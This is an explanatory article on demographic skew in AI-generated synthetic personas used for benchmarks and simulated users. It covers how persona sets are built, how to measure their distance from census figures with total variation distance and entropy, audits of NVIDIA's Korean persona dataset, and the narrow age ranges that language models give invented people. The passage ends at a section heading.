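# Demographic skew in AI-generated synthetic personas and its effect on benchmark validity

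## What are synthetic personas, and how do AI evaluations use them?

A synthetic persona is a description of a fictitious person. Researchers and developers give such descriptions to a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the model then acts as that person or tailors its answers to them. The description can be a list of attributes, a short text or both. An invented example:

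> Age: 58. Sex: female. Country: Poland. Education: vocational school. Occupation: bus driver.
>
> Halina drives a night bus in Łódź. She bought a smartphone to see photographs of her grandson. When a bill looks wrong, she would rather phone the company than message it.

The attributes are easy to count and to compare with official statistics. The text gives a model more information for writing as Halina would. Published personas vary widely in length. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a 27-year-old data analyst in Manhattan with an income, a religion, scores on five personality traits and a habit of tapping his feet. Others are one sentence long, such as "You are a conservative person", which Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found in their review of 63 papers, *Whose Personae?*

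Personas are older than language models. Batzner and colleagues recount that product designers and marketers have written them since the 2000s to represent types of customers. They first based personas on interviews and surveys, which were expensive and reached few people, and later on social media data. Using a language model removes most of this work, but it also removes the contact with real customers.

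A persona set is all the personas in one dataset or evaluation. Skew is a property of the whole set rather than of any one persona. An evaluation meant to cover the general public can include a 29-year-old graduate in California, but its persona set is seriously flawed if it contains hardly anyone else.

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person, usually one described in a persona, in conversation with the system under test. The persona is only text. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a project that builds simulated users for testing software, calls a persona record paired with a model a "persona agent". An evaluation of this kind can involve several models: one under test, one playing the user, often one grading the conversation, and perhaps another that wrote the personas.

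### How a persona set comes about

One way to create personas is to draw their attributes from population statistics rather than have a language model choose them. Li and colleagues at Columbia University do this for their Meta Personas, drawing age, sex, race and state from United States census data. But attributes are correlated, so a program that draws each one from its own table can produce somebody who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford health insurance. To avoid this, the program needs data on how often attributes occur together, which statistical offices publish for only some attributes.

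MatrAIx goes furthest in this direction. Li and colleagues describe each person by up to 1,290 attributes, arranged in a graph that shows which attributes depend on which. The program fills in one attribute at a time, with age before education, and native language and region before command of English. For each possible value, it multiplies three numbers: the value's share in the whole population, an adjustment for the attributes already drawn, and a one or a zero for whether the combination is possible. For example, a native English speaker who knows no English gets a zero. The program then rescales the products to sum to one and draws a value. The full collection holds 8.3 billion records, some of which come from real people's biographies, product reviews and survey answers. The builders link two attributes only where a source reports the relationship, so much of the structure still rests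 on their own design choices.

A more common method is to sample a few attributes and let a model fill in the rest. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) starts from individual records in the American Community Survey, a large census survey. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, checks each combination of attributes for contradictions, which removes about 8.5% of them. A program adds personality scores using published probabilities, and GPT-4 then writes the open-ended parts, such as lifestyle.

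*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) is the newest large example, with 743,010 profiles. Country and occupation come from a fixed, hand-curated grid of 177 countries, 599 sub-regions and 575 occupations. Three openly available models write the rest, which consists of a background layer that includes age and education, and a style layer that covers such things as punctuation, typing errors and emoji. The grid determines which places can appear in the set, but including a place does not mean representing it in proportion to its population.

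Readers of papers that use synthetic personas need to know which attributes were sampled, because a model chose the rest. Li and colleagues at Columbia describe a series of levels at which the model adds progressively more detail. Every persona starts from the same sampled age, sex, race and state. At the next level, a model adds income, education and occupation, choosing from the Census Bureau's categories. It then adds politics and leisure in its own words, and at the highest level it writes a free-form description. Personas from the middle levels can fairly be described as "based on census data", even though a model chose everyone's level of education.

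The remaining way is to let the model invent the whole person. In the simplest version, someone sends the same request repeatedly and collects the replies. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) treats this as standard practice and reproduces it as a baseline for its own method. The baseline changes the random seed for each request and sets the temperature, which controls how likely the model is to choose something other than its most probable next word, to 0.7. All the variety among the personas has to come from that randomness and any examples in the request.

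Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) use a less obvious variant in *The Personality Trap*. For each of 826 sets of answers to a 24-item yes-or-no personality questionnaire, they tell a model to imagine the person who gave them. The model returns that person's age, gender, sexual orientation, race, religious belief, occupation, political orientation and location. Answers about temperament don't determine where someone lives, so the model has to supply the location.

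### What evaluations do with personas

Recruiting people for a study takes weeks, and every study costs money. Simulated people are available in hours, and a developer can run the same group again after changing the product, which is why they are used in quite different kinds of evaluation. In the review by Batzner and colleagues, personalisation was the main task in 44% of the papers, robustness in 22%, bias and fairness in 18%, and a specific domain such as healthcare in the remaining 16%.

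One use of synthetic personas is to simulate users when testing an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) does this for telephone support. In one task, a program switches a mock phone to airplane mode and dislodges its SIM card. The simulated user is given a name, a phone number and the information that the phone has shown "No Service" for hours. The agent has to talk the user through the repair while the user operates the phone. A program then checks whether the phone has a connection.

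Each of the 114 telecom tasks is randomly assigned one of three settings: no persona, an "easy" persona or a "hard" persona. The easy persona is a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with ordinary phone functions. The hard persona is a 64-year-old retired librarian who is overwhelmed by technology. These are the only two personas, and the older one is also less skilled and more anxious. If an agent did worse with the librarian, we could not tell from the score which of these differences was responsible.

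The earlier τ-bench, which covers airline and retail customers, has a similar loop of user, agent and automatic scoring. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses this loop but replaces the user simulator with real people, keeping the agent and the scoring unchanged.

Personalisation benchmarks use personas as customer profiles to test whether an assistant adapts to the person it is serving. *PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 such profiles. Their demographic details come from PRISM, an earlier dataset with 1,500 real participants that covers 75 countries. A model then wrote each person's preferences in up to 20 domains, from music to flights, and a summary of their past interactions with an assistant. In the test, a simulated user asks the assistant for help with a task, such as booking a restaurant. The assistant receives all, part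 or none of the profile, and a judge model rates from 1 to 4 how well it tailored its replies.

*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measures how much an assistant makes up about its user. The assistant receives three facts about a persona, typically the occupation and a hobby or two, while twelve other attributes stay hidden. A model wrote 72 of the 150 personas under constraints that spread them across occupations, ages and living situations.

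A third use is simulating survey answers. A model reads a profile and a question and picks an answer, sometimes without any conversation. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) takes its profiles from real respondents to two large surveys, the General Social Survey in the United States and the World Values Survey in 63 countries. For the American survey, the model sees age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views and party. It returns either a single answer or a probability for every option, and the researchers compare the result with people's actual answers. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the model a description of a group and asks what percentage of it would choose each option. Companies run similar exercises to choose product features or test advertising, usually because they have no human answers, so they have nothing to check the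 results against.

Researchers also use personas to test whether a model suits people with different values, a goal they call pluralistic alignment. Castricato and colleagues created 1,586 personas for this purpose. GPT-4 first answers a contested question without seeing any persona, and this answer stands in for what a model would tell an average user. It then rewrites the answer to fit one persona's values, and the researchers assume that this persona prefers the rewritten version. The dataset contains 317,200 such pairs of answers, built on 3,868 questions, and developers can use it to see which personas' preferences their own model meets. Any overall score is an average over the personas, so it depends directly on their mix.

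### Skew in a persona set

The target population of an evaluation is the group of real people its results are meant to describe. A persona set is skewed when its demographic makeup, such as its mix of ages or education levels, differs from that of the target population. An age peak is a cluster of personas in a narrow age range. An education floor is a level of schooling below which the set contains almost no personas. Country concentration means that most personas come from a few countries.

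Simple summaries can hide all of this. If every persona is 45, the average age may be close to the true average for adults, even though the set has no students or pensioners. Similarly, a set can include sixty countries but place 80% of its personas in two of them.

Personas can differ widely in their personal details and still have similar demographics, so detecting skew requires tabulating them as well as reading them. Suppose a model produces ten personas, including a paralegal in Toronto who keeps bees, a chemistry teacher in Leeds who drums in a wedding band, and a nurse in Denver who runs mountain trails. No two share a job or a hobby, and no sentence repeats. A tabulation could still show that all ten are between 27 and 36, have degrees, and live in one of three countries.

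Small samples make the gap harder to notice. A group that makes up 5% of the population will be missing from about 60% of random samples of ten people, so its absence from ten personas doesn't show that the full set is skewed. Its absence from a thousand would be strong evidence of skew, but few people read that many.

Asking for a "diverse" set of personas is also ambiguous, because the word can refer to two aims. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) distinguish density matching, where personas occur in the same proportions as real people, from support coverage, where the set includes every kind of person, however rare. They favour coverage for stress tests, arguing that unusual users cause many of the failures that matter and that a proportional sample contains few of them. That seems right for finding faults in a health assistant, for example, but estimating how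 well the assistant serves the public also requires realistic proportions. If the public includes people who left school early, a set of personas with a minimum education level is unsuitable for either purpose.

Composition error is the error in a score caused by including groups in the wrong proportions. Response error is the error caused by simulating a group's members inaccurately. A telephone-support test with too few older users has composition error, and one in which every older user panics when told to reboot probably has response error.

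Survey researchers have long made a similar distinction between errors of representation and errors of measurement, and Chen and colleagues apply it to simulated respondents. Their profiles belong to real people, so they test the answers. Li and colleagues at Columbia argue that most earlier work on bias in language models also focused on how the models played their personas and took the personas themselves for granted. But a persona set can be flawed before any model plays it. Even if a model simulated each one perfectly, a thousand thirty-year-old graduates would be a poor test of how a phone company's agent treats its customers.

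## Which population should a persona set match, and how is the distance measured?

A persona set is skewed only in relation to some group of real people, and the designer of an evaluation has to choose that group. The usual choices are a country's residents or a product's users. The thousand thirty-year-old graduates might work well for testing a website that helps young professionals find flats. For a stress test, a designer may instead want equal numbers from every group, even if some groups are small in real life.

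### Residents, users or equal groups

Residents are the natural population to match when the results are about the public, as in a simulated opinion survey or a test of a tax office's chatbot. They are also the easiest to check against, because statistical offices publish data on their age, sex and region.

A company that wants to know how its own customers will fare needs personas that match those customers rather than the whole country. In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 61% of American adults under 30 said they used ChatGPT, compared with 55% of those aged 30 to 49, 37% of those aged 50 to 64 and 19% of those 65 and over. Some services also attract better-educated people. According to Pew's *Social Media Use in 2021* (2021), 51% of graduates used LinkedIn, compared with 10% of people with a high school diploma or less. A persona set full of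 young graduates could therefore roughly match a product's users while badly misrepresenting the national population.

Outside researchers seldom have access to a company's user records, but they can estimate the demographic mix of its users from surveys. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) did this for X, formerly Twitter, in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They ran accounts on the platform just after the 2024 US election to see what X's algorithm would show to different people, and OpenAI's GPT-4o chose which posts each account liked or ignored. To make the personas behind the accounts resemble X's users in age, they multiplied each age group's share of the population by the proportion of that group who use X, then rescaled the products to sum to 100%.

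| Age | Share of US population | Usage rate | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 13.3% | 84% | 20.8% |
| 30–49 | 25.8% | 81% | 38.9% |
| 50–64 | 19.0% | 73% | 25.8% |
| 65+ | 17.1% | 45% | 14.4% |

The population shares add up to only 75% because children make up the rest. People aged 65 and over are 23% of the adults in this table but 14% of the estimated users.

The usage rates look wrong, though, because they are identical to Pew Research Center's 2021 figures for people who use any social media site. Only about a quarter of adults used Twitter then, and in a 2026 Pew survey about a fifth of Republicans and a fifth of Democrats used X. Halving every rate would leave the rescaled shares unchanged, but the shares do depend on how steeply usage falls with age, which differs a great deal between platforms. In 2021, 70% of adults under 30 and 50% of those aged 65 and over used Facebook,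 compared with 65% and 2% for Snapchat. The audit's weights describe social media users in general, whose ages may be quite different from those of X's users.

Even with correct weights, a small persona set can miss a group by chance. With 14 personas, Morosini and colleagues could expect two aged 65 or over, but they got none, which happens in roughly one such draw in nine. Three personas had versions of their accounts with birth dates that made them look 65 or older to X, but the model behind those accounts still acted as a younger person, as the experiment required. The audit can therefore show how X reacts to a birth date, but it can't describe older users' feeds because it included no older users.

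The same calculation with the 2026 rates for ChatGPT puts about 10% of users at 65 or over. This target will change over time. In 2023, adults under 30 were eight times as likely as those over 65 to use ChatGPT, and by 2026 they were about three times as likely, although Pew Research Center changed the wording of its question in the last year. The survey also includes anyone who ever uses ChatGPT, so somebody who tried it once counts as much as somebody who uses it all day. A developer interested in the typical conversation, rather than the typical user, would need to weight people by how much they use the product.

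A stronger objection to matching current users is that they are the people who stayed. If a voice assistant regularly mishears older customers, many of them will stop using it. A persona set that matches the remaining customers will contain few older people, and the assistant will score well partly because it has driven away those it serves badly. For a product meant to reach everyone, residents are the better target, even if current users are very different from them.

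Equal-sized groups serve another purpose, which is to test how an agent treats each group. If a third of 300 personas are over 65, a tester doesn't have to judge the agent's treatment of older people from a handful of conversations. Paglieri and colleagues favour covering every kind of person, and argue that little is lost by doing so because one can resample a covering set later to match a particular population. Resampling can match the proportions, but it can't add new personas. Their generator produces 25 personas at a time. If two of those were over 65 and the target required 22%, those two would have to represent more than a fifth of the population. They also measure coverage by how widely the personas' answers vary on questions about a given topic, such as diet and budget for customers of a food delivery app, so a set can cover every attitude to takeaway food and still include nobody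 over 65.

Many researchers do not choose a specific population. Batzner and colleagues sorted the 63 papers in their review by target population, and 27 of them (43%) targeted an undifferentiated "general population". Another 25% targeted the users of a platform, such as a Reddit forum about journaling, and 8% the people of a particular place. The rest dealt with fictional characters, occupations or patients. Because every paper was assigned a category, the review doesn't show how many stated their target explicitly. Only 22 of the 63 papers discussed in their main text whether their personas were representative, and 30 named no demographic attributes there.

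"General population" is too vague to check. Readers need at least a country, a date and a minimum age to look up the official shares. Batzner and colleagues propose a checklist in which authors state whom their personas represent and which attributes they include. They also recommend publishing the complete persona set and its demographic shares, which others need to calculate how far the set is from the target.

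### From shares to a distance

The marginal distribution of a single attribute, such as age, is the share of people in each of its categories. In an invented population, 40% of adults are under 40, 38% are aged 40 to 64 and 22% are 65 or over. A persona set for this population has shares of 80%, 19% and 1%. Its share of under-40s is 40 percentage points too high, and its shares of the middle and oldest groups are 19 and 21 points too low.

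Total variation distance (TVD) turns these gaps into one number. It adds them up without regard to sign and halves the total:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\left|q_c-p_c\right|$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of category $c$ in the reference distribution and $q_c$ is its share in the persona set. In the invented example, the distance is (0.40 + 0.19 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.40. The sum is halved because each misplaced persona is counted twice, once in the surplus of one group and once in the shortage of another.

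A TVD of 0.40 means that we would have to replace at least 40% of the personas with personas from other age groups to match the population. It is also the largest error in the share of any combination of the three age groups. Here, that error is in the share of people under 40, who are over-represented by 40 percentage points.

TVD ignores the order of the categories. Replacing 21 points' worth of pensioners with people in their fifties gives the same TVD as replacing them with people in their twenties, although the first mistake is arguably much smaller. The Wasserstein distance does distinguish the two, because it takes into account how many years each persona's age would have to change. TVD also misses differences within a category. If every persona under 40 in the example were exactly 32, the TVD would still be 0.40, so broad age bands can hide an age peak. Small groups also barely affect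 TVD. Leaving out a group entirely adds no more than 0.01 if it makes up 1% of the population. It therefore helps to report each group's share as well, both as a difference from its population share and as a ratio to it. In the example, the oldest group is 21 points too small, which means that 21 of every 22 older people are missing.

Researchers also use entropy, which measures how evenly a set spreads over its categories:

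$$H(q)=-\sum_{c}q_c\log_2 q_c$$

Entropy is zero if everyone belongs to one category and highest if all categories are the same size. With three categories, the maximum is 1.58 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an "effective number" of groups, which is 2.9 for the invented population and 1.7 for its persona set. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) applies a related measure to the opinions in models' answers and describes broad coverage as necessary but not sufficient for faithful simulation.

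The formula contains no reference distribution, which is convenient when no suitable official figures exist. But this also means that entropy doesn't measure whether a persona set matches any population. The table adds two more invented persona sets to the example.

| | Under 40 | 40–64 | 65+ | TVD from population | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 40% | 38% | 22% | 0 | 1.54 |
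| Skewed young | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Youngest and oldest swapped | 22% | 38% | 40% | 0.18 | 1.54 |
| Equal groups | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 0.11 | 1.58 |

The set with the youngest and oldest shares swapped has the same entropy as the population but nearly twice the share of older people. A set with equal groups has higher entropy than the population. This suits a stress test, whose designer wants spread and deliberately accepts a TVD of 0.11.

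### Combinations of attributes

So far the example has only had ages. The joint distribution gives the share of each combination of attributes, such as people over 65 without a degree. We can always recover the marginals from it by adding up, but we cannot work out the joint distribution from the marginals alone. If a program draws age and education separately, each combination gets the product of its two marginal shares:

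$$q(\text{age},\text{education})=p(\text{age})\times p(\text{education})$$

This is correct only when the two attributes are unrelated. Suppose 40% of the invented population have a degree, and degrees are less common among older people. The figures below are percentages of the whole population or persona set.

| Age | Population, degree | Population, no degree | Personas, degree | Personas, no degree |
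|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 24 |
| 40–64 | 16 | 22 | 15.2 | 22.8 |
| 65+ | 4 | 18 | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |

The persona set matches the population exactly on age and on education, with a TVD of zero for each. Over the six combinations of age and education, however, the TVD is about 0.10, and the set has more than twice as many older graduates as it should. Splitting people into finer groups can raise the TVD but never lower it, so two distances are comparable only if they use the same categories.

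### A million Korean personas and the official figures

Nemotron-Personas-Korea, which the chipmaker NVIDIA released in April 2026, is a good test of these measures. It contains records of one million fictitious adults aged 19 to 99. Hugging Face's *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics* (2026), an introduction to the dataset, counts 7 million personas because each record has seven descriptions, covering such things as work, travel and food. A statistical model drew the adults' demographic attributes using official data, and a language model, Google's Gemma 4, then wrote the descriptions. The dataset therefore shows how closely a carefully sampled set can match its target population, but not what happens when a language model generates the ages.

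Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared synthetic persona data with Korea's official statistics on sex, age group and province. Two sexes, six age groups and 17 provinces make 204 combinations, or cells. Their main reference was the resident register for April 2026, which lists 44 million people aged 19 and over.

The TVD was 0.0005 for sex, 0.0055 for province and 0.0159 for age. For all three together it was 0.0181, so the share of any subgroup made up of sex-province-age cells is wrong by at most 1.81 percentage points. The error is that large only if the subgroup consists of all the over-represented cells. The largest error in a single cell was 0.15 points, for women aged 70 and over in Seoul.

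To give a sense of scale, Song and Hong ask how many people a survey would need for its margin of error to be that large. The usual 95% margin for a random sample of $n$ people, for an answer that half of them give, is $1.96\sqrt{0.25/n}$. Setting it equal to the TVD and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\left(\frac{0.98}{\mathrm{TVD}}\right)^2$$

A value of 0.0181 is equivalent to a survey of about 2,900 respondents, nearly three times the size of an ordinary opinion poll of 1,000, which has a margin of about 3.1 points. The invented persona set, with a TVD of 0.40, would be equivalent to a survey of six people.

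Sampling error shrinks as a survey grows, but a persona set with the wrong proportions keeps the same composition error at any size, even with a million records. The 1.81 points are a limit on that error only. A proportion estimated from the personas could be off by more than that if the model answers wrongly for some groups, which Song and Hong did not test.

They also provide two yardsticks that other studies could copy. The first is the distance expected from chance, which averaged 0.0051 when they drew a million records at random from the official joint distribution. The personas' distance of 0.0181 is 3.5 times that, so chance does not explain it. The second is the distance for a set with perfect marginals but no relationship between the attributes, which was 0.0520. After reweighting to match the marginals, the personas' distance was a seventh of that, so the reweighted personas kept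 most of the relationship between age, sex and province.

Chance matters much more for the persona sets people normally use, because they are far smaller. The noise varies inversely with the square root of the number of records. On the same 204 cells, a set of 1,000 personas drawn without bias would typically have a TVD of about 0.16. That figure is therefore not evidence of bias in a set of 1,000, although it would indicate a serious problem in a set of a million.

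### The same personas, a different reference

The distance of 1.81 points depends on which official figures the dataset is compared with. When Song and Hong used other figures, the result changed by a factor of three.

| Official statistic | Date | Koreans living abroad | Foreign residents | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident register | April 2026 | Included | Excluded | 0.0181 |
| Resident register | January 2025 | Included | Excluded | 0.0075 |
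| Resident register | October 2024 | Included | Excluded | 0.0083 |
| Census, nationals | November 2024 | Excluded | Excluded | 0.0056 |
| Census, all residents | November 2024 | Excluded | Included | 0.0142 |
| Census, nationals | November 2025 | Excluded | Excluded | 0.0139 |
| Census, all residents | November 2025 | Excluded | Included | 0.0149 |

The largest possible error against the 2024 census of nationals is 0.56 points, equivalent to that of a survey of about 30,000 people. Every row uses the same personas.

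The register's date matters because Korea is ageing quickly. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the share of registered adults aged 70 and over rose from 15.2% to 16.3%, and the share aged 19 to 29 fell from 14.5% to 13.7%. The personas' shares are 15.2% and 14.6%, and no age group differs from the January 2025 register by more than 0.11 percentage points. The personas include too few older people compared with the April 2026 register, but the passage of time explains this better than a biased model does. Over those 15 months the register moved by 0.0160, more than twice the distance between the personas and the January 2025 figures.

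The official tables also count different populations. The register counts people at their registered address, including Koreans who are studying or working abroad. The census counts people who live in the country, and its figure for all residents includes 1.9 million foreign adults, about 4% of the adult total in 2024. The 2024 census populations for all residents and for nationals only differ by 0.0131. This is more than twice the distance between the personas and the census of nationals, so at this level of precision the choice of official table matters more than the quality of the personas.

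The evaluation's purpose should determine the reference population before anyone calculates a distance, so that nobody chooses a reference because it gives the smallest number in the table. Korean election polls have to weight their respondents by the composition of the electorate, and pollsters use the register for this, so a simulation of such a poll should use the register as its reference. A test of a hospital's assistant should include foreign residents, because hospitals treat them too. The relevant 2024 figure for that test is 0.0142, which understates the problem because it is based only on age, sex and province and doesn't measure whether the personas include any foreigners.

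NVIDIA names the Korean Statistical Information Service among its sources but doesn't specify the tables, dates or definitions it used. Song and Hong note that the closest match they found may not be the statistic NVIDIA used. They ask providers to publish these details, and users to repeat the comparison with current figures.

### Where the combinations fail

An earlier audit of the same dataset, *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026), reached a much less favourable conclusion because it looked at other attributes. Bae agrees that age, sex and province match well, but education does not match even on its own, as the share of personas with a bachelor's degree is 7.1 percentage points too high. Bae focused mainly on combinations of attributes. NVIDIA's documentation states that sex, income, education and field of study each influence a persona's occupation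 without interacting, and Bae used this statement to choose which combinations to check for errors.

Bae compared combinations of attributes using Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two attributes are associated. It ranges from 0, when knowing one attribute doesn't help predict the other, to 1, when the two are perfectly associated. Bae divided the value for the personas by the value for the official data and flagged any ratio below 0.7, a rule-of-thumb threshold.

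The clearest failure is in the relationship between field of study and occupation, where the ratio was about 0.34. Among people with education degrees, 83% of respondents to a Korean survey of recent graduates worked in professional jobs, compared with 40% of the personas. Among engineering graduates, 19% of respondents did clerical work, compared with 44% of the personas. The comparison is imperfect because the survey dates from 2018 and covers people who had graduated less than two years before, while the personas are of all ages. Bae repeated part of the comparison using only personas aged 23 to 26 with four-year degrees, and the gaps did not shrink.

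The personas include too few young men in military service. Service is compulsory for Korean men, and Bae estimates that 26–29% of those aged 19 to 22 are on active duty at any given time. Among male personas, the figure is 1.1% for those aged 19 to 25 and 1.7% for those aged 31 to 35. Including men aged 23 to 25 would lower the real figure somewhat, but it cannot explain a gap this large or the peak among men in their thirties.

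The third problem, with sex and occupation, is less clear-cut. Women hold 29% of the personas' jobs as plant and machine operators, against 10% in the official figures, and 40% of the managers' jobs, against 19%. Women are the majority of real clerical workers, but the personas include too few of them. The personas' occupations still differ by sex, but many are closer to an even split than they should be. The result on Bae's test depends on how the 2,120 free-text job titles are sorted into nine official groups. An automatic sorting gave a ratio of 0.58. After Bae reviewed 757 of the titles by hand, the ratio rose to between 0.71 and 0.73, just over the threshold of 0.7. The error is in the same direction either way, and having about three times the real share of women among machine operators matters more than whether the ratio is above or below 0.7.

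Some combinations passed. Marital status differs between men and women much as it does in the official data. First names also follow generational fashions. Of personas born before 1950, 14% have a name typical of that time, such as Yeongja or Sunja, compared with 0.25% of those born between 1990 and 2007. NVIDIA lists name statistics by birth year and sex among its sources, so the generator had a joint table to draw on. This fits the pattern of the failures, although Bae notes that outsiders cannot establish the cause of those failures without NVIDIA's cooperation.

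The American version of the dataset has a similar problem with jobs. Women's share of construction labourers is 46.5 percentage points higher than in census data. The French version showed no comparable errors, but it uses only eight occupation labels, and broad categories hide this kind of mistake.

Simulated answers can go wrong in the same way as attributes. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares two ways of making a model answer the World Values Survey as particular groups would. Training the model on demographic data brought the share of each answer closer to the human figures. Giving it personas was slightly better at matching how people's answers to different questions correlate, but neither method reproduced the human correlations.

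Nobody can check every combination of attributes. When Bae grouped the million Korean records by sex, age band, province, education and occupation, 89,215 records fell into groups of fewer than five, and official tables are rarely that detailed. The designer therefore has to decide which combinations could affect the result. For example, a test of a careers assistant needs the right jobs for each field of study, but a test of a weather app probably doesn't.

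## What ages do language models give the people they invent?

When a language model picks the ages itself, most of the people it invents are between their mid-twenties and late forties. The most common age depends on the model and the request, but people over 60 are rare or absent unless somebody asks for them.

### People invented from personality questionnaires

Amidei and colleagues gave five models the same request, to invent people from 826 completed personality questionnaires. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a small and a large version of Meta's Llama. The questions covered such things as whether the person is talkative, worries about debt or prefers to go their own way. The instructions set no age limits and did not mention who had answered the questions.

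Each model went through all 826 questionnaires ten times, and the people it invented were 28 to 32 years old on average. The runs were very similar on the attributes for which the paper gives figures, so another run would probably have produced much the same population. For example, 25.7% of the people GPT-4o invented were women, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points between runs.

GPT-4o produced the questionnaire answers in an earlier study, while simulating a sample of Spanish university students with a mean age of about 19. The five models made the simulated students roughly ten years older, so they weren't simply recovering the students' ages. But every set of answers imitated a student, so the paper cannot show what age a model would give someone who answered like a pensioner. All five models also date from 2024. The most serious limitation is that the paper reports age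 only as an average.

### What an average hides

Persona sets with an average age of 30 can have very different age distributions. If everyone is between 29 and 31, the ages are tightly clustered. If two-thirds are exactly 25 and the rest exactly 40, the model is repeating two numbers. If the ages run evenly from 18 to 42, the set covers young adults well but contains nobody over 42.

Five-year age bands give much more detail. In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini each invent 250 UK patients, as medical schools might do for teaching. They deliberately left age out of the request and compared the results with the 2021 census of England and Wales.

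| Age | Census | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 29.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 25–34 | 13.5% | 9.2% | 24.4% |
| 35–39 | 6.7% | 59.2% | 2.4% |
| 40–44 | 6.3% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 45–49 | 6.4% | 22.4% | 70.8% |
| 50–59 | 13.7% | 0% | 1.6% |
| 60 and over | 24.4% | 0% | 0% |

The average patient is about 39 for GPT-3.5 and 43 for GPT-4o mini, compared with about 41 for the average resident, if we place everyone in the middle of their five-year age band. Neither model produced a patient under 25 or over 56. The averages are close only because the missing children and older people cancel out.

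Over 18 age bands, the total variation distance between the invented people's ages and the census is 0.71 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4o mini. A random sample of 250 residents would typically have a distance of about 0.10. Leaving everyone under 20 out of the census figures only lowers the models' distances to 0.66 and 0.73, so children account for little of the gap. Comparison with the census also understates how unrealistic the ages are, because older people tend to need more medical care and a realistic set of patients would be older than the population.

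About 71% of the patients GPT-4o mini invented are 45 to 49 years old and 19% are 30 to 34, with only 3% in the ten years between. Repeating a few ages would leave such a gap, but a general preference for middle-aged patients would not. The names are just as repetitive. Of the 250 patients, 186 have the first name John, and the whole set contains only nine different full names.

Models also return to the same few ages when they guess how old real people are. In *Enriching Datasets with Demographics through Large Language Models* (2024), models guessed the ages of finance professionals in Hong Kong from their names, and most of the guesses were round ages such as 35 or 45. For voters in Florida, the models often guessed round birth years such as 1900 or 1990. Guessing a real person's age is a different task from inventing a person, but 35 and 45 fall in the two bands where the GPT-3.5 patients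 are concentrated. Five-year bands can't show whether those patients are exactly 35 and 45, and few papers publish the counts for each year of age that could.

A much larger set of personas from a newer model also has a narrow range of ages. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) used gpt-oss-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to write 93,312 personas, one for every combination of ten cultural variables, such as religiosity, trust in other people and national pride. The prompt asked for an age but set no limits. The model put 67.7% of the personas in their thirties, 31.0% in their forties and 1.0% in their fifties. About 28 (0.03%) were in their sixties, and none were older. Only 0.2% were in their twenties, so a comparison that looked only for missing older people would overlook the shortage of young adults.

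*Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the larger of the two Llama models. The models wrote 500-word stories on 22 everyday subjects, and 198 of the requests described the person only as "a person". In the stories from those 198 requests, the main characters had a median age of 30, and the middle half were between 27 and 34. Only 6% were aged 40 to 59. Fifteen characters, or about 8%, were 60 or over, all of them from Gemini.

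Most of the stories did not state an age, so the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, estimate it from clues such as career stage and family relationships. This could have introduced its own age bias, but the median was also 30 among the 24% of stories that stated an age. Characters in stories may also differ from personas written for a test. Still, the lack of middle-aged characters is striking because the subjects included debt, online banking and rising prices, which concern people of every age.

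### Ages that designers rule out

Some ages are missing because the designers excluded them, so their absence is not evidence about the model. NVIDIA's Korean personas include no children by design, and Song and Hong did not count this as an error. Veenhuizen and O'Malley set no minimum age, so the absence of anyone under 25 came from the models. Either kind of gap can make a set unsuitable for a particular evaluation. For example, a set of adult personas cannot be used to test how a homework assistant treats twelve-year-olds.

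Upper age limits can cause problems that are easy to miss. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) used GPT-4 to write 310 biographies whose occupations followed the census of England and Wales. The researchers restricted ages to 16 to 60 so that the model would focus on occupation. They then added retired people to match the census without raising the limit, so the set includes retirees but nobody over 60. The paper acknowledges that the ages do not match the census.

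Even within the limits of 16 to 60, the ages clustered around an average of 39. Their standard deviation was 9.5 years, compared with 13 for ages spread evenly across that range. The upper limit explains why nobody is over 60, but not why so many people are close to 40. The model's own tendencies or the occupations it was given could explain that.

Designers may also choose a young population. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model that runs on users' own devices. To create personas for synthetic data, a program draws ages from a skewed distribution, Beta(2, 5), with a minimum of 18 and most people around 25 to 35. If the range were 18 to 80, for example, the distribution would peak at about 30 and put only 0.4% of personas above 65. The developers chose the personas' regions to resemble those of AI users, so they may have wanted a young set. But anyone who reused these personas to represent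 the public would have almost no older people, even though no language model had chosen the ages.

### How the request moves the peak

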